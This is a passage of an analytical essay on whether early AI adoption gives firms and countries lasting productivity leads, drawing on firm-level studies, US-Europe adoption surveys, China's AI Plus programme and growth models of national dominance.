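The American-owned establishments in Britain support both sides of the argument. Their know-how largely stayed inside the firm. British-owned firms in the same industries could buy the same computers and hire from the same towns, and American managers worked nearby. Yet between 1995 and 2003 the British-owned firms got much less from their IT than the American-owned establishments did. Other multinationals, which had plenty of money and experience, did no better than the British firms.

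But an American company that bought a British business could apparently make the acquired firm's IT more productive within two or three years, despite British labour law and a British workforce. The owner could install its practices in another country quite quickly, even though rivals had trouble copying them. Premise 4 can therefore hold between firms while failing between countries. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which engineers changed jobs at home but rarely went abroad.

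Suppose an American insurer is 20% more productive than its British rivals because of how it uses AI. If it buys a British insurer and raises its productivity by 20%, the gap in output per worker between the two countries narrows, and British customers and employees may share the benefit. However, the profits go to American shareholders, and the American parent still controls the know-how and decides how much of it to share with the British office.

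Takeovers can spread know-how only as far as governments and owners allow. American companies owned 8% of the establishments in the British data for 2001, and Britain was unusually open to foreign buyers. If a government blocked such purchases for security reasons, its country's companies would have to learn more slowly, as those in Japan and South Korea did. The leading country might also forbid its companies to take their best AI systems abroad. Both restrictions are likely between rival powers.

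## What early adopters of AI have gained so far

Wide productivity gaps existed long before AI, so testing the argument means checking whether firms that invested in AI then grew faster than similar firms that didn't. Babina and colleagues come closest to doing this, with 15 years of data on listed American companies.

Company accounts seldom show how much a firm spends on AI, so the economists measure AI investment by the growth in the share of employees whose jobs call for AI skills, from older kinds of machine learning to today's AI agents. If an insurer with 10,000 employees goes from 20 AI specialists to 120, its share rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. They measure organization capital by using job descriptions to identify the jobs that build lasting know-how for the firm. An engineer who turns the underwriters' unwritten rules into a shared system would presumably count, while one who answers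 one-off requests for data would not.

Long reports that between 2018 and 2024, each standard deviation of extra growth in the AI share was associated with 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. That is roughly one point a year, a useful but not overwhelming gain. A 7.5% gain would close about a ninth of the productivity gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile plants in Syverson's survey.

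Babina writes in her summary for the Robert H. Smith School of Business that the gains built up gradually over several years. Most of them came from AI jobs that build organization capital. These grew from about half of all AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share of other jobs that build organization capital stayed at around a third. These findings fit premises 1 and 2 well.

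Evidence from the previous decade fits the argument less well. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of firm-level data on AI, cites a study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson of AI investment between 2010 and 2018. They found that companies that invested early grew faster, mainly by creating new products, but that their productivity did not grow any faster. These companies may have been on the falling part of the J-curve, building know-how that raised productivity only after 2018. Or the AI of the time may have been too weak, so much of what they learned became obsolete once better AI arrived.

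The second result is that the gains were largest at companies that began with little organization capital, which counts against premise 3. Suppose a well-organized insurer is 20% more productive than a disorganized one, and both invest equally in AI. If the investment raises the first insurer's productivity by 0.5% a year and the second's by 2%, the gap closes in about 12 years.

This suggests catch-up but doesn't prove it. A company with little organization capital that still hired many AI specialists may have been unusual, such as a young firm with good prospects. The result also covers organization capital of every kind, so know-how about AI might still help a firm build more of that know-how.

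### Which firms adopt first

Disorganized firms may gain more from AI, but they are slower to adopt it. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI adoption in Britain rises from 24.3% among firms with fewer than 10 employees to 44.4% among those with at least 250. Good management is also more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that set targets well are more likely to use AI, as are firms that let people below head office develop products.

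Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), cited in *Position* (2026), found that across countries the firms adopting AI were mostly large and already productive.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined which listed American companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. All five researchers are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and they had access to the company's customer records. The typical adopter was much bigger than the typical non-adopter:

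| Median company in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275m | $210m |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113m | $10m |

Adoption varied with organization capital as well as size. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past overhead spending, the usual stand-in for organization capital. They used the totals for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have caused the differences in capital. A company with 2.7 times as much of this capital per employee was about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt, a large difference given that only 417 companies in the sample adopted and 11,784 did not. When the researchers left out technology companies and others that do a lot of research, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant.

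Some non-adopters may have been using a competitor to ChatGPT, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Among adopters, large companies used ChatGPT less per employee than smaller ones.

Firms with more organization capital therefore adopt AI sooner, while firms with less of it gain more from a given investment. The productivity gap between them widens only if the first effect outweighs the second. If the well-organized insurer invests three times as much as its rival and gains half as much from each dollar, its productivity rises 1.5 times as much and the gap widens. If it invests only 1.5 times as much, its productivity rises three-quarters as much as its rival's and the gap narrows.

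### Losses at American factories

Some early adopters have lost productivity. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories. Their main sample covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. They built an index of AI use from managers' answers about whether they used AI for six functions, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. None of it was the generative AI that became popular after 2022.

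Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the AI index had about 10% more value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases), but they were also mostly bigger. The difference shrank to less than 1% once McElheran and colleagues controlled for size, industry, and spending on computers and energy. After they also controlled for management, skills, age and machinery, plants with one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower TFP, so a researcher with less detailed records could easily have reported a gain.

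The true loss could be larger, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI for reasons that even these records don't capture. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrument, meaning something that changes how much AI a plant uses but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. Their instrument was whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and the estimates imply that their TFP was about 5% lower. Scaled up to a full standard deviation, about twelve times the observed difference in AI use, the implied loss is 44%.

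The 44% applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalized, so they may have lacked good data for the AI to learn from. The method leaves out plants that were certain to benefit, because they would have hired the experts anyway.

Scaling up by a factor of twelve also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. Managers who complain about a lack of AI expertise may be the ones with serious plans for AI, and their plants may be more productive for that reason. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups of plants where this complaint was unrelated to AI use, and found no clear link to productivity either. This is reassuring, but the direction of the effect is still much more believable than its size.

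The factories also seem to have suffered real disruption, beyond the accounting effect in the J-curve model. They accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. A firm that loses output this way hasn't necessarily gained a new asset.

### Recovery and the age of the firm

McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had lost about 2% in productivity since 2012, relative to other firms. But from 2017 to 2021, those that survived grew faster than other firms. Their employment rose by 0.8% more, their revenue by 0.5% more and their revenue per worker by 0.3% more.

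Those figures cover the whole four years, so at 0.3% per period a firm would need more than 20 years to make up a 2% loss. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently, but the recovery was clearly small. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues warn that their estimates of later growth are probably too optimistic.

The average hides a large difference between young and old firms. Their estimates imply these effects for one standard deviation more AI:

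| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

On these estimates, the young firm gained from the start and the oldest firm lost and did not recover, so neither followed the J-curve seen in the average. The last column is less certain than the one before it because the relationship between age and later growth is only marginally significant.

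Plants at least 25 years old also lost know-how. AI use led to a large drop in their structured management practices. Fewer workers knew the production targets, and ordinary employees were less often asked to review performance figures. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied relied on similar practices, such as whiteboards on which workers noted problems. An insurer could make the same mistake by replacing a weekly meeting about odd claims with an AI dashboard, and a year later nobody might notice a new kind of fraud.

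McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants. By the scaled-up method, the total loss there was 68% per standard deviation, and dropping the practices would alone have lowered TFP by about 32%. But the share depends on which cause is counted first. If a plant's TFP starts at 100 and the dropped practices are counted first, they lower it to 68 and everything else lowers it to 32, so the practices account for 32 of the 68 points lost. If everything else is counted first, it lowers TFP to 48, and the practices account for only 16 points.

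Either way, an early adopter can end up with less organization capital than a rival that waited. Babina and colleagues could miss this kind of loss because they count jobs that build know-how, not the meetings and routines a firm gives up. They also studied large listed companies in later years, when AI was better.

One result for factories does favour early adopters. Plants became more productive when other plants in the same firm used AI, although a plant's own use of AI lowered its productivity. A company with many sites may therefore gain from adopting AI early, even if productivity falls at the first site to use it.

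### Profit margins at the largest companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied about 500 of the largest listed American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI use from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the passages about AI in each annual report. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Two thirds of these were technology companies.

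The link between adoption and profit depends on the comparison. The table shows how net profit margin differs, in percentage points, from that of companies in the same group with a score of 1. An asterisk marks the non-technology results that are statistically significant.

| Depth of AI use | Simple comparison | Each company against its own other years | The same, also allowing for each sector's good and bad years |
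|---|---|---|---|
| Outside technology: pilot (3) | −2.4* | −2.7* | −1.7 |
| Outside technology: in production (4) | +2.7 | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| Outside technology: deeply embedded (5) | −2.9 | +12.6* | +15.0* |
| Technology: pilot (3) | −2.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Technology: in production (4) | +2.7 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Technology: deeply embedded (5) | +2.9 | +5.0 | +2.6 |

Yu and colleagues prefer the last two columns. They describe the pattern outside technology as a J-curve, with lower margins during pilots and higher ones after deep integration. The dip in margins is not statistically significant once they allow for each sector's good and bad years, and technology companies show no dip.

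The result for deep integration outside technology also reverses when companies are compared with themselves. These companies earned slightly less than companies without AI in the simple comparison, but far more than they had earned at lower levels of adoption. They had apparently started from unusually low margins. AI may have helped them recover, or they may have invested in AI because they were recovering and could afford it.

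The group is also small, with only 19 firms outside technology at the deepest level. When Yu and colleagues looked at market value instead of profits, leaving out two companies almost halved the estimate for this group. One company emerging from heavy losses could have a similar effect on the profit figures.

Revenue per employee did not clearly rise with AI adoption. This is a crude measure of productivity, but the result suggests that the higher margins don't yet reflect a large lead in efficiency. Yu and colleagues present all their results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them.

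### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three.

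This is consistent with Babina and colleagues, who found gains at companies that hired unusually many AI specialists. The typical firm does much less. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*, and the median number of employees was 118. Spending of about $300 per employee is unlikely to build much that a rival would struggle to copy.

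The executives in this second survey were more positive: on average, they credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. An earlier version of the research, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found the largest effects in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains executives perceived were larger than those in their firms' figures, perhaps because revenue takes time to rise.

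The two surveys also disagree, since one group reported a larger gain for a single year than the other expects over three. Executives may not know how much they have gained, because few firms measure what their output would have been without AI, and an honest guess could easily be wrong by a percentage point or two. The same problem affects the British government's October 2026 survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade), which asked businesses about AI's impact on their costs and productivity.

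Company accounts avoid this problem. *From the firm- to the application-level* cites research on European and American firms from 2019 to 2024 in which AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms. The research attributes this gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and other capital per worker. If that is right, the gain is weak evidence about accumulated know-how, because a rival with enough money can buy the same equipment.

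### Evidence on cause and effect

Almost all of these results are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Babina and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and the pandemic. But they can't easily rule out cases where a new chief executive hires AI specialists and fixes the supply chain in the same year. Causation could also run in the other direction, if companies hire AI specialists because they expect to grow.

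Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had just adopted with changes at firms that had not yet done so. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the constraint was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back more of the code for changes. An early adopter could gain a real advantage by learning to review code faster, but buying the tools early doesn't provide that advantage.

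The blog post *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes an experiment with 515 start-ups in a three-month training programme. It randomly assigned some founders to receive guidance on finding more uses for AI and reorganizing their work around it, so self-selection does not explain the results. Those founders found more uses, completed more tasks, won more customers and earned nearly twice as much revenue as the others, while needing less outside money.

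This strongly supports premise 1, since reorganizing made the difference. It is less favorable to premise 4, because the founders learned what they needed from outsiders within three months, as the Indian weaving plants had. But a start-up has few old routines to change, and an insurer with 10,000 employees could hardly reorganize that fast.

### Telling a growing lead from a one-off gain

Even a gain that AI certainly caused might not last. Suppose two equally productive insurers adopt AI three years apart, and each gains 2% a year in its first three years of use. After that, the gains might stop, continue at 2% a year, or speed up to 3% a year for the next three years and 4% for the three after that. The later insurer goes through the same stages three years behind. The early insurer's lead is then approximately:

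| What happens after three years of use | Lead in year 3 | Lead in year 6 | Lead in year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains stop | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gains continue at the same rate | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gains speed up | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The three cases look identical in year 3 and differ only after the later insurer has used AI for some time. Babina and colleagues' recent results cover six years, and McElheran and colleagues' growth figures cover four. Most firms had little or no AI for much of that time, so these studies mostly describe the first column.

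A better test would need each firm's adoption date and prior productivity, and would include firms that later failed. It would also have to separate a firm's own learning from improvements in the AI it buys. OpenAI's customer records offer a hint about how to separate the two. Among companies that had ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, use grew about fourfold by March 2026, so early customers kept finding more uses for it. But use accelerated in early 2026 among early and late customers at the same time. If experience had been the main cause, early customers should have accelerated first. Chatterji and colleagues think something affected all customers at once, such as a better product, which latecomers would get too. The records measure only use, so they can't show which firms became more productive.

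Babina and colleagues' data go back far enough for a more direct test, which would compare companies that invested heavily in AI before 2018 with companies that started in 2018 and invested just as much from then on. If the early investors grew faster after 2018, their early know-how was still helping them grow, and a lead that kept widening through 2024 would be the best sign yet of premise 3. If both groups grew equally, the early investors' additional years of experience brought them no extra growth.

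## From a productivity lead to national power

Even if some firms stay ahead for decades because they adopted AI early, their country may gain only a small lead. Suppose AI makes the firms that use it well 10% more productive, and these firms produce a fifth of the country's output. National productivity then rises by about 2%, so the country gains only that much even over a rival with no such firms. Other countries also get some of the benefit from these firms' work.

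### Gains that go abroad

Multinational companies take their methods abroad, as American owners did when they bought British businesses. AI companies go further and sell the technology itself to foreign customers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe. A German insurer can use the same model as an American insurer for about the same price.

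How the two countries share the benefit depends on competition between suppliers. Suppose an American AI service saves a German insurer $10 million a year and costs its supplier $1 million to provide.

| Competition | Price | Benefit to the German insurer | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $9m | $1m | $8m |
| A few suppliers | $5m | $5m | $4m |
| Many suppliers | $2m | $8m | $1m |

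Tom Davidson makes the same point about AGI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A single American AI company could charge German manufacturers enough to keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of them.

Foreign customers can benefit even when firms in their country learn nothing. If AI halves the cost of writing software in America and competition then halves the price, American programmers produce twice as much per hour, but part of the benefit goes to foreign buyers.

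### What stays at home

The supplier's profits go to its shareholders, some of whom live abroad. Its home government can tax those profits, unless the company reports them in a country with lower taxes. Its engineers mostly live and spend their wages nearby, and when they change jobs they often take what they know to another local firm. Local suppliers, such as data-centre builders, get orders and experience.

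A country can therefore stay ahead in income after others have caught up in productivity. If there is only one supplier, the German insurer may work as efficiently as an American one, but most of the benefit still goes to the United States. Income probably matters more for national power, because a government can spend only what it can tax or borrow.

### AI use in the United States and Europe

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and again in early 2026. They also compared official surveys of firms.

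| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI in their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |
| Working time that AI saves, averaged over all workers | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The European figure for time saved comes from Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research. Americans also spend 5.2% of all working hours using AI, roughly twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

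Bick and colleagues first examined how much of the gap in adoption comes from differences in countries' workers and firms. Graduates, younger people and employees of large firms use AI more in every country, so a country with more of them should have more users. These differences, along with those in occupation and industry, account for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap. They explain all of Sweden's gap but none of Britain's, because Britain's mix of workers and firms is slightly more favourable to AI use than America's.

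Most of the rest of the gap has to do with employers. Among workers whose employer provides neither AI tools nor training, 47% use AI if the employer encourages it and 10% if not. When Bick and colleagues include encouragement, they account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain.

This does not establish that encouragement increases AI use, since employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it, and people who use AI may be more likely to notice the encouragement. It also does not explain why American employers encourage AI more. Bick and colleagues found that firms that reward good performance and deal with poor performance are more likely to encourage AI, and that American firms score highest on these practices. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern with computers. The American lead in AI use may therefore come from an older lead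 in management, which would help the United States even if it had started later.

The effect on productivity is still small. The time savings imply that AI has raised output per hour by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in the United States than in the European countries, or about 0.2 to 0.4 points a year over the roughly three years since ChatGPT appeared. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and some may not spend the time they save on more work.

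Industry data suggest larger effects. In European industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher, cumulative productivity growth was 2 to 5 percentage points higher over periods ending in 2024. Bick and colleagues found no clear relationship between adoption and productivity growth for 2015 to 2019, which makes it less likely that these industries had always grown faster. But they don't claim that AI caused the difference, which is surprisingly large for years when most European firms didn't use AI.

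National differences in AI adoption are growing in percentage points but shrinking relative to average adoption. Between 2021 and 2025, the standard deviation of firms' AI use across European countries rose from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points. But average use in the EU rose from 8% to 20%, so the standard deviation fell from about 60% of the average to about 50%. The early insurer's lead followed the same pattern, growing in units of know-how but shrinking as a ratio.

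In an interview with Brookings, Bick said he expects the countries that are behind to catch up eventually, as they did with earlier technologies. Poorer countries did catch up in how soon they got those technologies, but Comin and Mestieri found that they fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

### China's "AI Plus" programme

China's government is trying to spread AI through the whole economy with its "AI Plus" programme, but official adoption figures are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites a state planning agency figure for the AI "penetration rate" in key industries of above 80%. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cited an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Both figures could be right if officials count an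 industry as soon as some of its firms use AI, but neither article gives a definition.

User counts are clearer, though they are weak evidence of productivity. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The newsletter China Innovation Watch compares China's share at the end of 2025, 42.8%, with 54.6% in the United States. But the American figure covers only working-age adults, so the comparison makes China look further behind than it is. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* objects that what matters is how people use AI, on which there is much less data. In the survey Yicai Global reports, the most common use was asking a chatbot questions.

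The programme's targets have a similar weakness. By 2028 the government wants more than 20,000 large software companies to use AI development platforms, and it wants 100 flagship applications for AI agents (ChinaTechNews, *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration*, 2026). A company could count towards the first target by installing a platform that its programmers rarely open. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that China would not bring AI into 90% of its economy by 2030. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, presents a case for optimism and a case for pessimism.

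The more than 30 "pilot bases" that Xinhua describes may matter more than the targets. They test uses of AI and turn the results into standards that other firms can follow. If this works, a Chinese factory that adopts AI early will soon lose its lead over other Chinese factories, because they will easily learn what it learned, but China as a whole will gain more from each lesson. So a government that wants a national lead may have good reason to shorten the leads its firms hold over one another.

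### How small differences in growth add up

If one country's productivity grows faster than another's by a constant amount each year, its lead compounds like interest:

| Extra growth per year | Lead after 20 years | Years until twice as productive | Years until 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10% | 139 | 923 |
| 1 point | 22% | 70 | 463 |
| 2 points | 49% | 35 | 233 |
| 26 points | 100 times | 3 | 20 |

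If the American advantage over Europe kept growing by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, it would reach about 4% to 8% after 20 years. The last row corresponds to the hundredfold lead in many of Sytsma's simulations.

The American lead over Europe has already grown faster than that. Bick and colleagues report that output per hour rose by 85% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, against 29% in the euro area. American productivity therefore grew about 1.2 points a year faster, and rose by 43% relative to the euro area's. On Draghi's figures for the whole EU, the relative gain was about 20%. Either gain is a large economic change, and it made Europe more dependent on American technology companies. But European governments still regulate those companies and often disagree with Washington.

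Power also depends on a country's total output, which is output per worker times the number of workers. If a country's productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than its rival's, but its workforce shrinks by half a percent a year while the rival's stays the same size, its total output doesn't gain on the rival's.

The Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, mostly over about ten years, ranging from around 1% to 45%. These estimates put a rough ceiling on the GDP lead a country could gain from AI. Goldman Sachs, for example, expects a 7% rise worldwide. If AI raised American GDP by 7% and GDP elsewhere by 5%, the American lead would be about 2%. Even if other countries gained nothing, the lead would be only 7%.

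The Council think recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, since AI spending added 1.3% to American GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. This is a weak argument, because the cost of building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later finds a productive use for it. The Council also note that private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the EU. That is good evidence about where AI companies will earn their profits, but not about whether American or European insurers and hospitals will use AI better.

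The Council's list also includes a different kind of estimate, from the economist Robin Hanson. He calculated in 2001 that output might grow by 45% a year if machines could do every human task. That would be fast enough for a hundredfold lead, but only if other countries didn't share in the growth. The Council treats AGI as mostly outside its report's scope, so its question about a second Great Divergence concerns only the AI that exists today.

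### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In an interview with The Wire China, he contrasts AI with new medicines. A company that is first with a new drug can earn a great deal from it, but a general-purpose technology makes a country richer only once ordinary businesses, such as a small firm in Iowa, use it.

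Ding bases this on three industrial revolutions, which UBS summarizes. Britain led in steam power but later lost its position to the United States and Germany. In the late twentieth century, Japanese companies led in products such as memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

Ding attributes the winners' success to having more people with ordinary engineering skills. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes him comparing training many general electrical engineers with producing a few of the best experts. If a country has 500 brilliant AI researchers, they may build the best model, but they can't help every insurer and hospital use it. Ding also recommends close links between universities and companies, so that new knowledge reaches firms quickly.

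There are only three cases, and the countries differed in other ways. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources, so it might have overtaken Britain even with fewer engineers. AI could also weaken the link between skills and diffusion. If an AI agent can redesign an insurer's claims process by itself, the insurer needs fewer engineers, and a country that has trained many loses some of its advantage.

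People who accept Ding's thesis still disagree about who is ahead. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding describes an essay he co-wrote that treated China as a fast follower of the United States. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports and hospitals. The available figures can't settle who is ahead because officials in the two countries measure adoption so differently.

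RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to American policy. It recommends a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon" and rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI that one country will win in the next few years. RAND also published Sytsma's simulations, in which a few months' head start can end in overwhelming dominance, so its researchers evidently don't all agree.

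### Could gradual progress still end in dominance?

Some writers on AI safety have argued since 2019 that one country or AI project could come to dominate the world even if progress is gradual. They reason that a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have defeated the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, though no country ever got that far ahead. But if AI makes progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

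The flaw is that faster progress also shortens the lead a country already has. Suppose dominance takes a 30-year lead and the world normally produces 10 important ideas a year. Dominance then requires 300 ideas that nobody else has, and a country three years ahead has 30. If the pace rises to 100 ideas a year, 300 ideas is only three years' worth of progress, but the country's 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. If it discovers 10 of the 100 new ideas each year and keeps them secret, while its rivals keep none of theirs secret, it needs another 27 years to reach 300.

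It could get there sooner if its secret ideas helped it find more. Sytsma's model represents this self-reinforcing research with a positive λx. But a company that keeps its best technology secret has less money for chips than competitors that sell theirs. A government can pay for a secret project out of taxes, so the argument works better for large countries than for companies. Even then, the country has to put its ideas to use, and a design from 30 years ahead is worth little if its factories can't yet make the parts.

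Davidson's argument is about economic growth. For most of recent history, large economies have not grown faster simply because they were large. AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to make more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Davidson illustrates the idea with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose two economies neither trade nor copy each other, and they start with 60% and 40% of world output. If the larger one grows by 3% a year at first, the smaller one grows by 2%.

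| Year | Growth rate of the larger economy | Its share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 63% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 98% |

If the two economies had kept growing at 3% and 2%, the larger one's share would have been only 67% in year 33. Just after year 33, the formula gives infinite output, so in reality growth would have to slow at some point.

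Davidson's conclusion depends on several conditions, and he holds it tentatively:

- The leader needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could raise its share to about 70%, if that share grew as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
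- The leader has to accept losses from cutting back trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, so it would have to replace foreign suppliers or use its strong position to negotiate better terms.
- It has to stop other countries from copying its technology. Davidson considers this the most doubtful condition, since American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States.

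Davidson thinks a bloc of allies might meet these conditions if it extended today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He adds that a country could make even a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar energy available in space.

None of this follows from the slow argument, because know-how that makes insurers and hospitals a little more productive each year doesn't make growth accelerate without limit. Davidson also sets aside how other countries might respond by force. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't dictate terms to Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons.

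### What the slow argument implies for strategy

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) links each of three views of AI to a strategy. Sprinters expect AGI soon and want the United States to do everything it can to reach it first. Marathoners expect AI to spread from one sector to the next, and the slow argument fits their view. Skeptics warn against overbuilding.

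A simple example shows when widespread use matters more than having the best model. Suppose country A gets each new model six months before country B, but only 40% of A's economy uses AI well, compared with 60% of B's. B's current model makes its users 10% more productive, so B's economy gains 6%. If six months of progress adds 1 point, A's users gain 11% and A's economy gains 4.4%. A's economy gains more than B's only if six months of progress adds more than 5 points. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives credited AI with a gain of just 1.8% in all of 2025. A has this six-month lead only if its AI companies keep their new models from foreign customers.

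The slow argument therefore supports training engineers, improving management and helping good firms expand. Bick and colleagues found that AI training did not predict AI use once they accounted for encouragement and access to tools, which suggests that courses alone may not achieve much. A government could start with its own offices and hospitals, where it is the employer and can provide both the encouragement and the tools.

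*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the marathon as a contest to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Preventing accidents therefore also helps a competitor win it. An insurer that gains $5 million a year from AI but has a $20 million failure every five years is only $1 million a year better off. A more careful rival that gains $4 million a year and has failures just as often, but half as costly, is $2 million a year better off.

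A country can pursue more than one of these strategies. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into the economy. But money and skilled people are limited, and which strategy to favour depends largely on whether AI research becomes self-reinforcing. If it does, a ten-year programme to train engineers may finish too late to matter.

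If it doesn't, rivals have time to respond. A country that falls behind by one percentage point a year is about 5% behind after five years and can still copy the leader's policies, hire its engineers or buy better AI from someone else. In Sytsma's simulations, too, leads that came from accumulation were much easier to stop. But the response will also be slow, because engineers who start their degrees this year will not reach firms for several years, and the firms will then need more time to change how they work.
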